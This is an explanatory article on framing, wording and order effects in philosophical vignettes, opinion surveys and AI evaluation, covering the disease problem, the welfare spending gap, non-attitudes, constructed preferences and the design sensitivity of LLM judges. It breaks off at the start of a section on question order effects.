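# How Context and Question Wording Change People's Judgements, in Philosophy and in the Evaluation of AI

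## Elicited judgements and how their sensitivity is measured

An elicited judgement is an answer that someone gives because they were asked for it, such as a verdict on an imagined case, a reply to a pollster or a score for a chatbot's output. Philosophers, survey researchers and AI developers all use such answers as evidence. Researchers in all three fields have found that the answers can change when the asker alters a background detail, rephrases the question or asks another question first. How much the answers change, and whether the changes are mistakes, matters for any theory, poll or AI system that relies on them.

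Philosophers use cases to test general claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* (2017) gives an example from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates considers the claim that knowledge is just true belief. He replies that a skilled lawyer can talk someone into a belief that happens to be true, and that such a belief would not be knowledge. Anyone who agrees has a reason to give up the claim. Today such cases are usually vignettes, short written scenarios that end with a question. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have put vignettes to large groups of people instead of trusting their own reactions.

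In an opinion survey, a pollster asks a sample of the public the same questions and reports the percentage who gave each answer. These percentages are used to estimate something the pollster cannot observe directly, such as support for a policy. To measure how much the answers depend on how a question is asked, survey researchers run split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of the sample receive different versions of the question.

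AI developers need to know which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, or whether a message counts as hate speech. They ask people and, increasingly, language models (LLM judges). On a rating scale, the rater gives a single output a number, perhaps from 1 to 7, or a label such as "offensive". Raters may use the scale differently, so one may give a 5 to an output that another would give a 3. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, which avoids that problem but doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad.

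Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each output a number *r*, to predict which of two outputs raters will choose. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If 75% of raters prefer A, its number is about 1.1 higher than B's, and if 60% do, it is about 0.4 higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with high numbers. The formula does not distinguish a preference for A from an effect of how the developer asked, so if new instructions reduce the share of raters who choose A from 75% to 60%, the training signal changes too.

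### What changes between two versions

The instrument consists of the question, the instructions, the response scale, the order of the items and the layout. An experiment on sensitivity varies one thing and compares the answers, and what the results show depends heavily on what it varies.

Some experiments change the case itself. In a study of whether people would divert a runaway trolley away from a group of workers, for example, the researcher might raise the number of workers from five to fifteen. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of 109 articles on framing and left out such changes because they alter the facts being judged. Other experiments keep the facts and rephrase the question. Any resulting change in the answers is a wording effect, and it is a framing effect if the two phrasings are meant to be equivalent. An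 order effect comes from what a person saw or answered earlier. Situational factors, such as a bad smell in the room, lie outside the text.

A shift in people's answers is evidence of error only if the feature that changed should have made no difference. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) gives the example of a person who judges that turning the trolley is wrong. She is committed to the same verdict when the same story is told in a Scottish accent. If the accent would reverse her verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing which one.

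Few real manipulations are as clean as the accent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that one case gives a reader evidence about the next. If so, it may be reasonable for the reader to answer differently when a different case comes first. Phrasings treated as equivalent must also mean the same thing to the people who read them, and researchers dispute whether they do even in the most famous example in the field.

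### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that it had to choose between two programmes.

One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 of 600 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. A separate group of 155 read about deaths instead. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble.

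In the lives-saved version 72% chose the sure option. In the deaths version 22% did.

Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a walk in the mountains. If which of two peaks looks taller changes as a traveller moves, she will conclude that some of her impressions are wrong, even if she cannot measure the peaks. They admitted that choices have no counterpart to the true height of a mountain. They also did not call the reversals irrational, since looking for other ways to frame a problem may not be worth the effort.

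According to the objection about equivalence, a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two versions then offer her different choices, and she can sensibly prefer the sure option only in the lives-saved version. McDonald and colleagues think that objections of this sort need settling scenario by scenario, and add that frames that really are equivalent would still reveal unreliability. Whoever commissioned the questions has a problem either way, because even if every respondent reasoned well, one questionnaire would have found a large majority for the sure option and the other a large majority against it.

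### From a gap between groups to a claim about individuals

The 50-point gap equals the share of people whose choice depended on the wording only if the change in wording would move nobody's choice in the opposite direction. Demaree-Cotton reads gaps as such shares. In her illustration, 90% of people call an action right under one frame and 20% do under another, and she infers a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person would have judged differently under the other frame. This inference holds only if nobody would call the action right under the second frame but not under the first.

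Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design for this problem, which means that each person saw one version. Nobody knows what any of the 307 students would have chosen in the other. Suppose, though, that the two groups were alike, that the percentages are exact, and that each person has one settled answer to each version. Everyone then falls into one of four cells, and a single unknown, *x*, fixes all of them:

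| | Sure option in deaths version | Gamble in deaths version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure option in lives-saved version** | 22 − *x* | 50 + *x* | 72 |
| **Gamble in lives-saved version** | *x* | 28 − *x* | 28 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Here *x* is the percentage of people who go against the trend, choosing the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the sure option when they are described as deaths. Another (50 + *x*)% go with the trend, so (50 + 2*x*)% in total answer the two versions differently. No cell can be negative, so *x* must be between 0 and 22. The total therefore ranges from 50% when *x* is 0 to 94% when *x* is 22. At that upper limit, 72% switch with the trend, 22% switch against it, and the remaining 6% gamble both times.

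Demaree-Cotton's method gives the lower bound on the share of people who switch. In her illustration, that share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The range can be wider when the gap between the groups is small. If half of each group had chosen the sure option, the gap would be zero, but the share who switch could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With about 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 40 to 60 points. More participants would shrink that interval but would not bring the bounds of 50% and 94% any closer together, because the data don't show how each person's answers to the two versions are related. Finding that out requires a within-subjects design, in which the same people answer both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue on similar grounds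 that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects.

### Asking the same people twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave both versions of the disease problem to 292 Princeton undergraduates, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Of these students, 72% chose the same option both times, about 21% switched in the expected direction, and about 7% switched in the opposite direction. A few of that 7% may have been wavering, and would have changed their answer even if they had read the same version twice.

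The 28% is far below the minimum of 50% from the original experiment, but the frame still affected these students. In their first answers, 25% gambled when the text counted lives saved and 57% when it counted deaths, a gap of 32 points. The net movement across both answers was only about 14 points (21 minus 7), probably because many students recognised the problem and stuck to what they had said before. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought were more consistent than the rest (79% against 65%), yet the frame affected their first answers just as much.

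Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, found a similar pattern among 89 students at Wichita State University. In their first answers, 76% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 27% in the deaths version. With both answers from every student included, the figures were 62% and 34%. They regard between-subjects and within-subjects designs as ends of a continuum, since a researcher can print both versions on one page, put them on separate pages or leave weeks between them. In a further experiment, they asked students who had both versions in front of them to guess the hypothesis, and 32% guessed correctly under very lenient marking.

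A within-subjects study therefore narrows the bounds but risks changing what it measures. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, tried to avoid this by having 43 undergraduates make 480 choices each in the laboratory. The choices varied in the disease, the number of people and the odds of survival, and each had a time limit of one or three seconds. Matching versions are hard to spot among so many choices, but making hundreds of quick decisions is a rather different task from thinking carefully about one.

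Between-subjects designs can also distort judgements. Lambdin and Shaffer recount an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which separate groups rated how large a number is, and 9 got a higher average rating than 221, though presumably nobody thought 9 was larger. Birnbaum attributes this to people comparing the one number they see with others of the same number of digits. The same could happen to a rater who scores one chatbot answer in isolation and has to supply her own standard of comparison.

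### Effect size

To compare experiments that use different questions and scales, researchers convert their results into an effect size. The most common is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the sure option counts as 1 and the gamble as 0, the group averages in the disease problem differ by 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *d* is roughly 1.2. The typical framing experiment finds a much smaller effect. McDonald and colleagues report a pooled between-subjects *d* of 0.50, before any correction for unpublished studies.

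The value of *d* depends on how much people disagree as well as on how far their judgements move. A half-point shift on a seven-point scale gives a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is one point and 0.25 if it is two. Within-subjects studies often use the same name for a different statistic, the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If every rater went up by almost exactly half a point, the changes would hardly vary, so this *d* would be very large even though the shift was only half a point. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing the two statistics directly.

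### Reliability, sensitivity, performance and validity

Sensitivity to the instrument is easy to confuse with other faults in a measurement. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out four criteria for telling these faults apart. The task force wrote the criteria for people who use generative AI in surveys, but they also apply to human raters.

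Validity concerns whether the answers measure what the researcher thinks they measure. Performance is how well the rater does the task by an explicit standard, such as agreement with expert coders. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the researcher repeats the same process under the same conditions. Sensitivity is how much the results change under reasonable changes to the prompt, procedure, inputs or model. Design sensitivity, a narrower term, is how much the answers change when one reasonable instrument replaces another. Rothschild and colleagues put validity first because without it a high performance score may reflect success at a related task instead. They add that high sensitivity can itself cast doubt on validity.

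A respondent can be perfectly reliable and still be completely sensitive to wording. For example, someone might always choose the sure option when the disease problem describes outcomes as lives saved, and always gamble when it describes them as deaths. If she were given either version a hundred times, she would answer it the same way each time, but her answer would depend entirely on which version she was given.

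Language models come fairly close to this. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs differed in whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together or separately (and in which order), whether it received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

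The median kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same design, and 0.76 when only the design changed. Agreement with the majority label of human raters, which the study used to measure performance, was lower still at 0.54, and the study did not test whether those labels capture hate speech. Batching alone lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A researcher who ran one combination three times would usually have found close agreement between the runs, but could not have told from that agreement where in the range her estimate fell.

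## Explanations of why the same person answers differently

When new wording changes someone's answer, she may have understood the question differently, thought of different reasons, or had no opinion in the first place. Better wording will not uncover an opinion she doesn't have, but if she understood the two questions differently, both answers may be accurate.

### Four steps to an answer

A widely used model divides answering a question into four steps. In the survey version described in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine them into a judgement and choose a response. A later book by Tourangeau, Rasinski and Lance Rips splits these steps into smaller tasks. For example, according to Effortmark's *Book review*, the first step includes working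 out what information is sought and linking the question's key terms to concepts.

Earlier questions have more influence on how people interpret a later one when its topic is unfamiliar. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare. Respondents have to decide what "welfare" covers, but most Americans know the word, so earlier questions can change their interpretation only to a limited extent. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, which few had heard of. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions, apparently because respondents took it for an anti-inflation measure. When Tourangeau and Rasinski repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, explaining the issue in the question removed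 the effect.

Next, the respondent recalls some of what she knows and feels about welfare, and the wording affects what she recalls. In split-ballot experiments on the same survey, more people said that the country spent too little when the question mentioned "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, reports Tom Smith's explanation that "welfare" reminds people of waste and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" reminds them of people in real need. Earlier questions can have a similar influence, but not always in the expected direction. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that a block of questions about the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads lowered support for welfare spending. They suggest that people who notice a prompt may reject the thoughts it brings to mind.

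The respondent then has to weigh what she has remembered, perhaps a neighbour who needs help against a news story about fraud. She also needs a standard of comparison, since spending can look high next to last year's budget and low next to the defence budget. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people watched about 40 minutes of television news and then rated President Carter. Among those who had seen more stories about energy, overall ratings matched ratings of his energy policy more closely. These viewers may have given energy more weight or remembered it more easily, and Tourangeau and Rasinski say the two are hard to separate.

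Finally, she has to fit her judgement to the options. If she thinks spending is slightly low, she could reasonably say either "too little" or "about right". She may also adjust her answer to agree with an earlier one, or say "about right" to avoid looking extreme after asking for more money for several programmes in a row.

The model shows where wording and context can affect an answer, but it is much worse at predicting which way the answer will move. Tourangeau and Rasinski found shifts towards and away from the earlier material at every step, and admitted that they had not identified all the variables involved. The model is also compatible with very different views of what, if anything, a respondent believes before the interviewer asks.

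### No opinion, or several reasons

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many respondents have no opinion to report. His data came from Americans who answered the same policy questions in three interviews, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as those from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first answers should have been worse predictors.

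Converse concluded that one group of people had fixed opinions and another chose almost at random. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises his view as being that the second group politely picked one of the options on offer. Converse later called these answers non-attitudes. If a share *p* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. For this to equal 65%, *p* must be 30%. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted the others less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

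Random answers alone cannot explain a wording effect, because people who answer at random would split evenly whichever version they received. The non-attitudes explanation works only if people without opinions also take cues from the wording. If people with opinions ignore those cues, the gap between versions cannot be larger than the share of people without opinions. The 50-point gap in the disease problem would then mean that at least half of the students had no opinion about it.

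Zaller and Feldman think that people's answers usually change because they hold conflicting views. In their theory, most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations, and they answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. In May, one teacher in their study wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools.

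Suppose that 80% of someone's considerations favour more spending and that she answers from the first one she thinks of. She will favour more spending in 80% of interviews, and any two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she thinks of three considerations and follows the majority, two of her answers will agree about 81% of the time. This is why Zaller and Feldman expect people who think of more considerations to give more stable answers. A new wording changes her answer by making some considerations easier to recall, but has no effect on someone whose considerations all favour the same answer.

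Good evidence supports this last prediction. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and others in which earlier questions shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. The shift averaged 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. The answers of other respondents did not shift.

Zaller and Feldman also interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what had come to mind as they answered. On government job guarantees, 91% of those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer both times, compared with 50% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced, although the balanced group had only seven people. People may have made some of these remarks to justify an answer they had just given. That would explain why remarks correlated with answers at about 0.7 on average when people made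 them after answering, but at only about 0.4 when they made them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute the difference mostly to coding errors.

Zaller later acknowledged that his theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape, such as those of voters who judge parties by what they do for particular groups.

Interviewing the same people two or three times does little to help choose between Converse and Zaller. Instead of Converse's two groups, suppose that everyone leans one way on a two-sided question and has a 77% chance of answering accordingly each time. Two answers from the same person would then agree 65% of the time, as in Converse's data. In both models, 47.5% of people would give the same answer in three interviews, because if each person's chances stay constant and her answers are independent, the three-interview figure always equals 1.5 times the two-interview figure minus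 0.5. Ten interviews would easily distinguish the models. About 30% of people would give the same answer every time in Converse's model, but only about 8% would if everyone leaned one way.

### Preferences that depend on the method

In Zaller's model, each respondent has a stable mix of considerations, so with enough interviews a researcher could estimate which way each person leans. The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that people always have a stable leaning to estimate. His paper *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering, and that the preference they form depends on how the researcher asks.

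His main example is a pair of bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer bet** | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| **Long shot** | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

When the gamblers chose between the safer bet and the long shot, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. We therefore can't easily tell which bet these people preferred. Interviewing them again would not help much, because a researcher who always asked for prices could keep finding that they valued the long shot more.

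Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price pay more attention to the amounts they could win, because a price is also an amount of money. In an experiment that supports this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. Economists tried to eliminate reversals with stronger incentives and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they really preferred, or just learned to avoid the penalties.

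The same problem could affect AI developers, who collect both scores and pairwise choices. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use non-attitudes and constructed preferences as categories for human ratings of AI outputs.

### Saving effort

Jon Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing concerns motivation. Answering a difficult question well takes effort, and some respondents settle for an answer that seems good enough. They may search their memories only briefly, or skip retrieval and judgement. They might choose the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, endorse the status quo, give every item in a list the same rating or say "don't know". *Satisficing*, an early paper based on the General Social Survey, links the behaviour to topics that respondents rarely think about or do not find important.

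A satisficer may have an opinion that she does not bother to work out or report. Her answers may also be very stable, since someone who always picks the first option will pick it again if asked next month. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, treats satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step model, which neglects motivation.

### Reasonable shifts

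A shift is sometimes a sensible response to a different question, though the explanations so far have mostly treated it as a fault in the answer. In the 1985 General Social Survey, Rasinski found that 68% of conservatives thought the country spent too little on "dealing with drug addiction", but only 44% thought so of "drug rehabilitation". Moderates gave almost the same answer to both. Someone who would rather spend the money on policing than on rehabilitation could consistently say that the country spends too little on dealing with addiction but not on rehabilitation.

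A respondent may also interpret the same words differently. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) point out that people bring the norms of ordinary conversation into survey interviews. One norm, which the philosopher Paul Grice described, is to be informative and avoid repetition. Tourangeau and Rasinski apply it to a survey in which fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall if they had just answered a question about their marriage. These respondents may have taken the second question to mean "Apart from your marriage, how happy are you?" The finding has not always replicated, possibly because people take the general question as a request for a summary when it follows questions on several areas of life.

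The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie extend this reasoning to framing effects. They argue that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry information. Someone who calls a glass half empty, for example, has probably seen it fuller. In the disease problem, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people seems to recommend it, while one who says that 400 people will die seems to warn against it. A listener can reasonably take this apparent advice into account even if she knows that the outcomes are the same. This explanation differs from the objection that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, because it does not require the listener to misunderstand the numbers.

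In an experiment, however, the researcher assigns the frame at random, so the hint carries no information. Respondents do not normally know this. The argument therefore supports their reasoning, but it does not justify using their answers to measure what they think about the programmes themselves.

An earlier question can also give someone a good reason to change her mind. An American who has just said that Russia should let American reporters work there may realise that fairness requires the United States to admit Russian ones. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that such changes can last, in which case her revised answer may be a better guide to her views than her initial one.

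### Stable intuitions that conflict

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that a framing effect need not involve any instability. He reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at once, though they cannot all be correct: the sure option seems right when the text describes lives saved, the gamble seems right when it describes deaths, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between the two.

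Knobe compares this to the problem of free will. A philosopher may feel that genes and environment completely explain all behaviour, that behaviour explained this way is not free, and that some behaviour is free. She can find each claim compelling every day for years and still not know which to give up. Similarly, a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns that it is an illusion. Knobe applies the idea to intuitions in general, as part of a wider claim that they are stable.

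If Knobe is right that people have all three intuitions at once, two people who see different frames may have the same intuitions, and the experiment reveals a different one in each person. At least one of the three must still be wrong. However, Knobe's evidence is his own experience of the problem, and a philosopher who has thought about it for years may not be typical.

### Telling the explanations apart

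The table compares what each account predicts in four tests. Some predictions are the theorists' own, and others are inferences from their accounts.

| Account | Same question after a delay | Adding "don't know" | Showing both frames | More expertise or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitudes** | People without opinions change at random | They choose it, and the remaining answers are more stable | People without opinions still answer at random | Effects shrink as people form opinions |
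| **Considerations** | Answers vary around a personal average | People with mixed views still answer | More reasons come to mind, so answers converge | Effects usually shrink |
| **Constructed preferences** | Similar answers if the method is the same | Little change | People may form a new, consistent preference | Effects persist without practice and feedback |
| **Satisficing** | The same shortcut can give the same answer | Some people with opinions choose it too | Many repeat their first answer | Effects shrink with effort |
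| **Informative frames** | Same answer | Little change | The hints cancel out | Effects persist, since careful readers notice hints |
| **Conflicting intuitions** | Same answer | Little change | Both intuitions remain | Both intuitions remain |

A delay is most informative when combined with a change of wording. A researcher could give some people the same version twice and others two different versions, with a delay long enough for them to forget their first answer. If people answer at random, the two groups will be equally inconsistent. If Knobe is right, the first group's answers will hardly change, while many people in the second group will switch to the answer the second version encourages.

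Offering a "don't know" option can considerably reduce the number of people who give an opinion. In Zaller and Feldman's study, an average of 38% of the least politically aware respondents gave no opinion when the question offered that option, compared with 4% when it did not. Among the most aware, the figures were 16% and 3%. The two forms of the survey also differed in other ways, so the option may not explain the whole difference. Converse and Krosnick would both expect this pattern, Converse because some people have no opinion and Krosnick because some are saving effort. To test these explanations, an interviewer could press the people who chose "don't know" for an answer, and ask again a few months later. Those without opinions should answer at random, while those who were saving effort should be more consistent if they now make the effort.

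Among the Princeton students who answered both versions of the disease problem, the frame had a smaller effect once both answers were counted. This result does little to distinguish between the explanations, because nearly all of them allow for it. The students might have combined both sets of reasons, ignored two hints that cancelled out, or repeated their first answer. To test Knobe's account, a researcher could show people both descriptions together and ask which option *seems* right under each, and then which one they would choose. Knobe would expect the first two answers to differ even among people who make a single consistent choice. To test Sher and McKenzie's argument, a researcher could tell respondents that a computer had picked the wording at random. The framing effect should then shrink if it comes from hints, but not if it comes from conflicting intuitions.

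The evidence on expertise and effort counts against ignorance or laziness as a general explanation. In Rasinski's 1984 data, 51% of respondents with some college education said the country spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities", but only 18% said so of "assistance to big cities", a gap of 33 points. Among people who had not finished high school, the gap was 19 points. Education is only a rough guide to knowledge of urban policy, but if wording mainly influenced people who knew little, the gap should have been larger among the less educated respondents.

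Extra thought did not reliably make answers more stable either. Zaller and Feldman expected that it would, and asked half of their respondents to discuss the ideas in a question before answering it. Among the least politically aware, answers given a month apart were less correlated in this group than in the other half of the sample (0.45 against 0.68 on job guarantees). Among the most aware, there was no consistent difference. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the other half could say that they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less aware did so and were left out of the figures. But Zaller and Feldman also take seriously an explanation from the psychologist Tim Wilson and his colleagues, who found that asking people for their reasons can make their answers less reliable. People who have to give reasons think of arguments they can put into words, and may neglect the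 feelings they would otherwise have based their answer on.

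## Survey experiments on question wording and order

The General Social Survey (GSS) has run split-ballot experiments on its spending questions since 1984. Some respondents hear the names the survey has used for eleven national problems since 1973, such as "welfare", and others hear alternatives, such as "assistance to the poor". Rasinski reports that in 1985, among respondents who gave an opinion, 19.8% of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little on it, compared with 65.2% of those asked about assistance to the poor.

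### The welfare gap

Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, compared the two sets of names in 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents in all. The table shows the average gap in the percentage who answered "too little" for eight of the eleven problems. For the other three (defence, foreign aid and space exploration), the gap was less than one percentage point.

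| Name with more support | Name with less support | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Education | Improving the nation's education system | 4.0 |
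| The environment | Improving and protecting the environment | 1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 |

Welfare is an extreme case, since the median gap across the eleven problems is 4 points. Names that stated an intended result usually received more support than plain labels, but for education the plain label received slightly more.

The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey, and Smith found no statistically significant change over the 20 years. A researcher could therefore have used either name to track changes in opinion, even though the two give very different impressions of how much support there is. The crime gap averaged about 12 points up to 1994 and about 8 afterwards. Smith suggests that more people may have realised that the crime rate was no longer rising, but he had no easy way to test this.

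Other surveys show the same contrast. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith) looked at polls by several organisations from 1968 onwards and found that support for helping the poor was on average 39 points higher than support for welfare. *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results* (Coppock and McClellan, 2019) found a large gap among Americans surveyed on two online platforms, Lucid and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2021) repeated the experiment on Lucid twelve times in 2020 and found the gap every time.

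The gaps were smaller online, however, averaging 0.44 standard deviations compared with about 1.0 in the GSS interviews (Peyton, Huber and Coppock 2022, online appendix). The pandemic was probably not the reason, since two earlier online experiments gave 0.46. Peyton and colleagues suspect that inattention weakened many of their results, because someone who doesn't read a question can't react to its wording. But inattention alone would explain this difference only if more than half of the online respondents had ignored the wording. Most of the 2020 versions also asked whether spending should go up or down, instead of whether it was too high or too low.

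### Different names or different programmes?

Smith thinks that "welfare" reminds people of waste and bureaucracy, but his evidence is indirect because he had no survey question about waste. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely than others to say that their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so. Smith found the correlation between views on taxes and views on welfare in four of six surveys, but it was absent in 1985.

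He also considered whether "welfare" is a code word for race. Support for spending correlated about equally with tolerant racial attitudes under both names (0.23 for "welfare" and 0.24 for "assistance to the poor" in 1984), so he concluded that racial associations do not explain the gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correlation would stay the same if the word "welfare" lowered everyone's support equally. Coppock and McClellan add that the gap was nearly identical among white, black and Latino respondents in the 2016 GSS, which counts against the idea that it comes mainly from white respondents' prejudice.

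A simpler possibility is that people think the two names describe different social programmes, and Peyton and colleagues cite evidence for this from Huber and Paris (2013). For example, someone might take "welfare" to mean cash payments and "assistance to the poor" to include food, shelter and medical care. She could then want more money for one but not the other without contradicting herself.

Two other results fit this explanation. In two of the twelve experiments in 2020, the same people answered both questions, and the gap was about as large as when separate groups answered them. Peyton and colleagues infer that respondents felt no pressure to make their answers match. They would presumably have felt some if they had thought both questions were about the same programmes. In 1984, part of the GSS sample heard a third wording, "caring for the poor". In Rasinski's data, 69.6% said the country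 spent too little on this, compared with 64.1% for "assistance to the poor", so a warmer phrase about the same people raised support by only 5.5 points.

The welfare gap is therefore a large wording effect but a doubtful example of a framing effect. The same doubt applies to some recent polling. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) reports a survey of 1,035 American adults in which 45% supported an "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally and 76% supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants. The path to citizenship was only for people who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, but Morris attributes the difference entirely to wording. Morris also says 51% of respondents contradicted themselves on immigration, though some of them may have cared about those conditions.

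### Forbidding, allowing and freedom

Other experiments use questions much closer in meaning. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that more Americans opposed *allowing* speeches against democracy than supported *forbidding* them, although not allowing a speech seems to amount to forbidding it. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, note that another team has since found the same effect in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages.

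Even here the two questions may not be quite equivalent, since "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Someone who would refuse the speaker a public hall but not want the police to stop him speaking elsewhere could reasonably answer no to both.

In 1974 Schuman and Presser tried a subtler change in wording. They asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. When the question was whether he should be "allowed to speak", 65.8% said yes, compared with 71.7% when it was whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak".

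Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They used probability samples, selecting people at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers. The table shows how much mentioning freedom raised the percentage who would allow the speech. Only the increases in the first five rows were statistically significant.

| Country | Change (points) | "Free" or "freedom" in the national anthem |
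|---|---|---|
| Germany (two samples) | +4.3 and +8.0 | Yes |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | Yes |
| Netherlands | +4.1 | Yes |
| Canada | +3.5 | Yes |
| United States (two samples combined) | +2.8 | Yes |
| Norway | +1.9 | No |
| Sweden | +1.2 | Yes |
| Denmark | +0.5 | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 | No |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | No |
| France | −0.9 | No |

Silber and colleagues argue that mentioning freedom sways people only in cultures that prize it. In the eight countries for which they had survey data on how much people value being free, the effect was larger where people valued it more. They then used national anthems as a rough indicator of how much each of the eleven countries prizes freedom. Mentioning freedom raised support by 3.8 points in countries whose anthems include the idea and by 0.2 points in the others. If their explanation is right, the missing effect in France doesn't cast doubt on the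 American result, which they replicated in the United States.

That last point seems right, but the cultural explanation is less secure. Respondents were asked whether they resembled someone who "likes to be free and not depend on others", which concerns personal independence more than free speech. The French anthem lacks the word "liberty", but the national motto begins with it. The translations also differed. The Danish and Norwegian questions, for example, mentioned using freedom of expression. At least 79% of people in every country would have allowed the speech anyway, so there was limited room for an increase. Silber and colleagues adjusted for this, but with so few countries it is hard to separate a love of freedom from the other differences between Germany and France.

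### Effects of an earlier question

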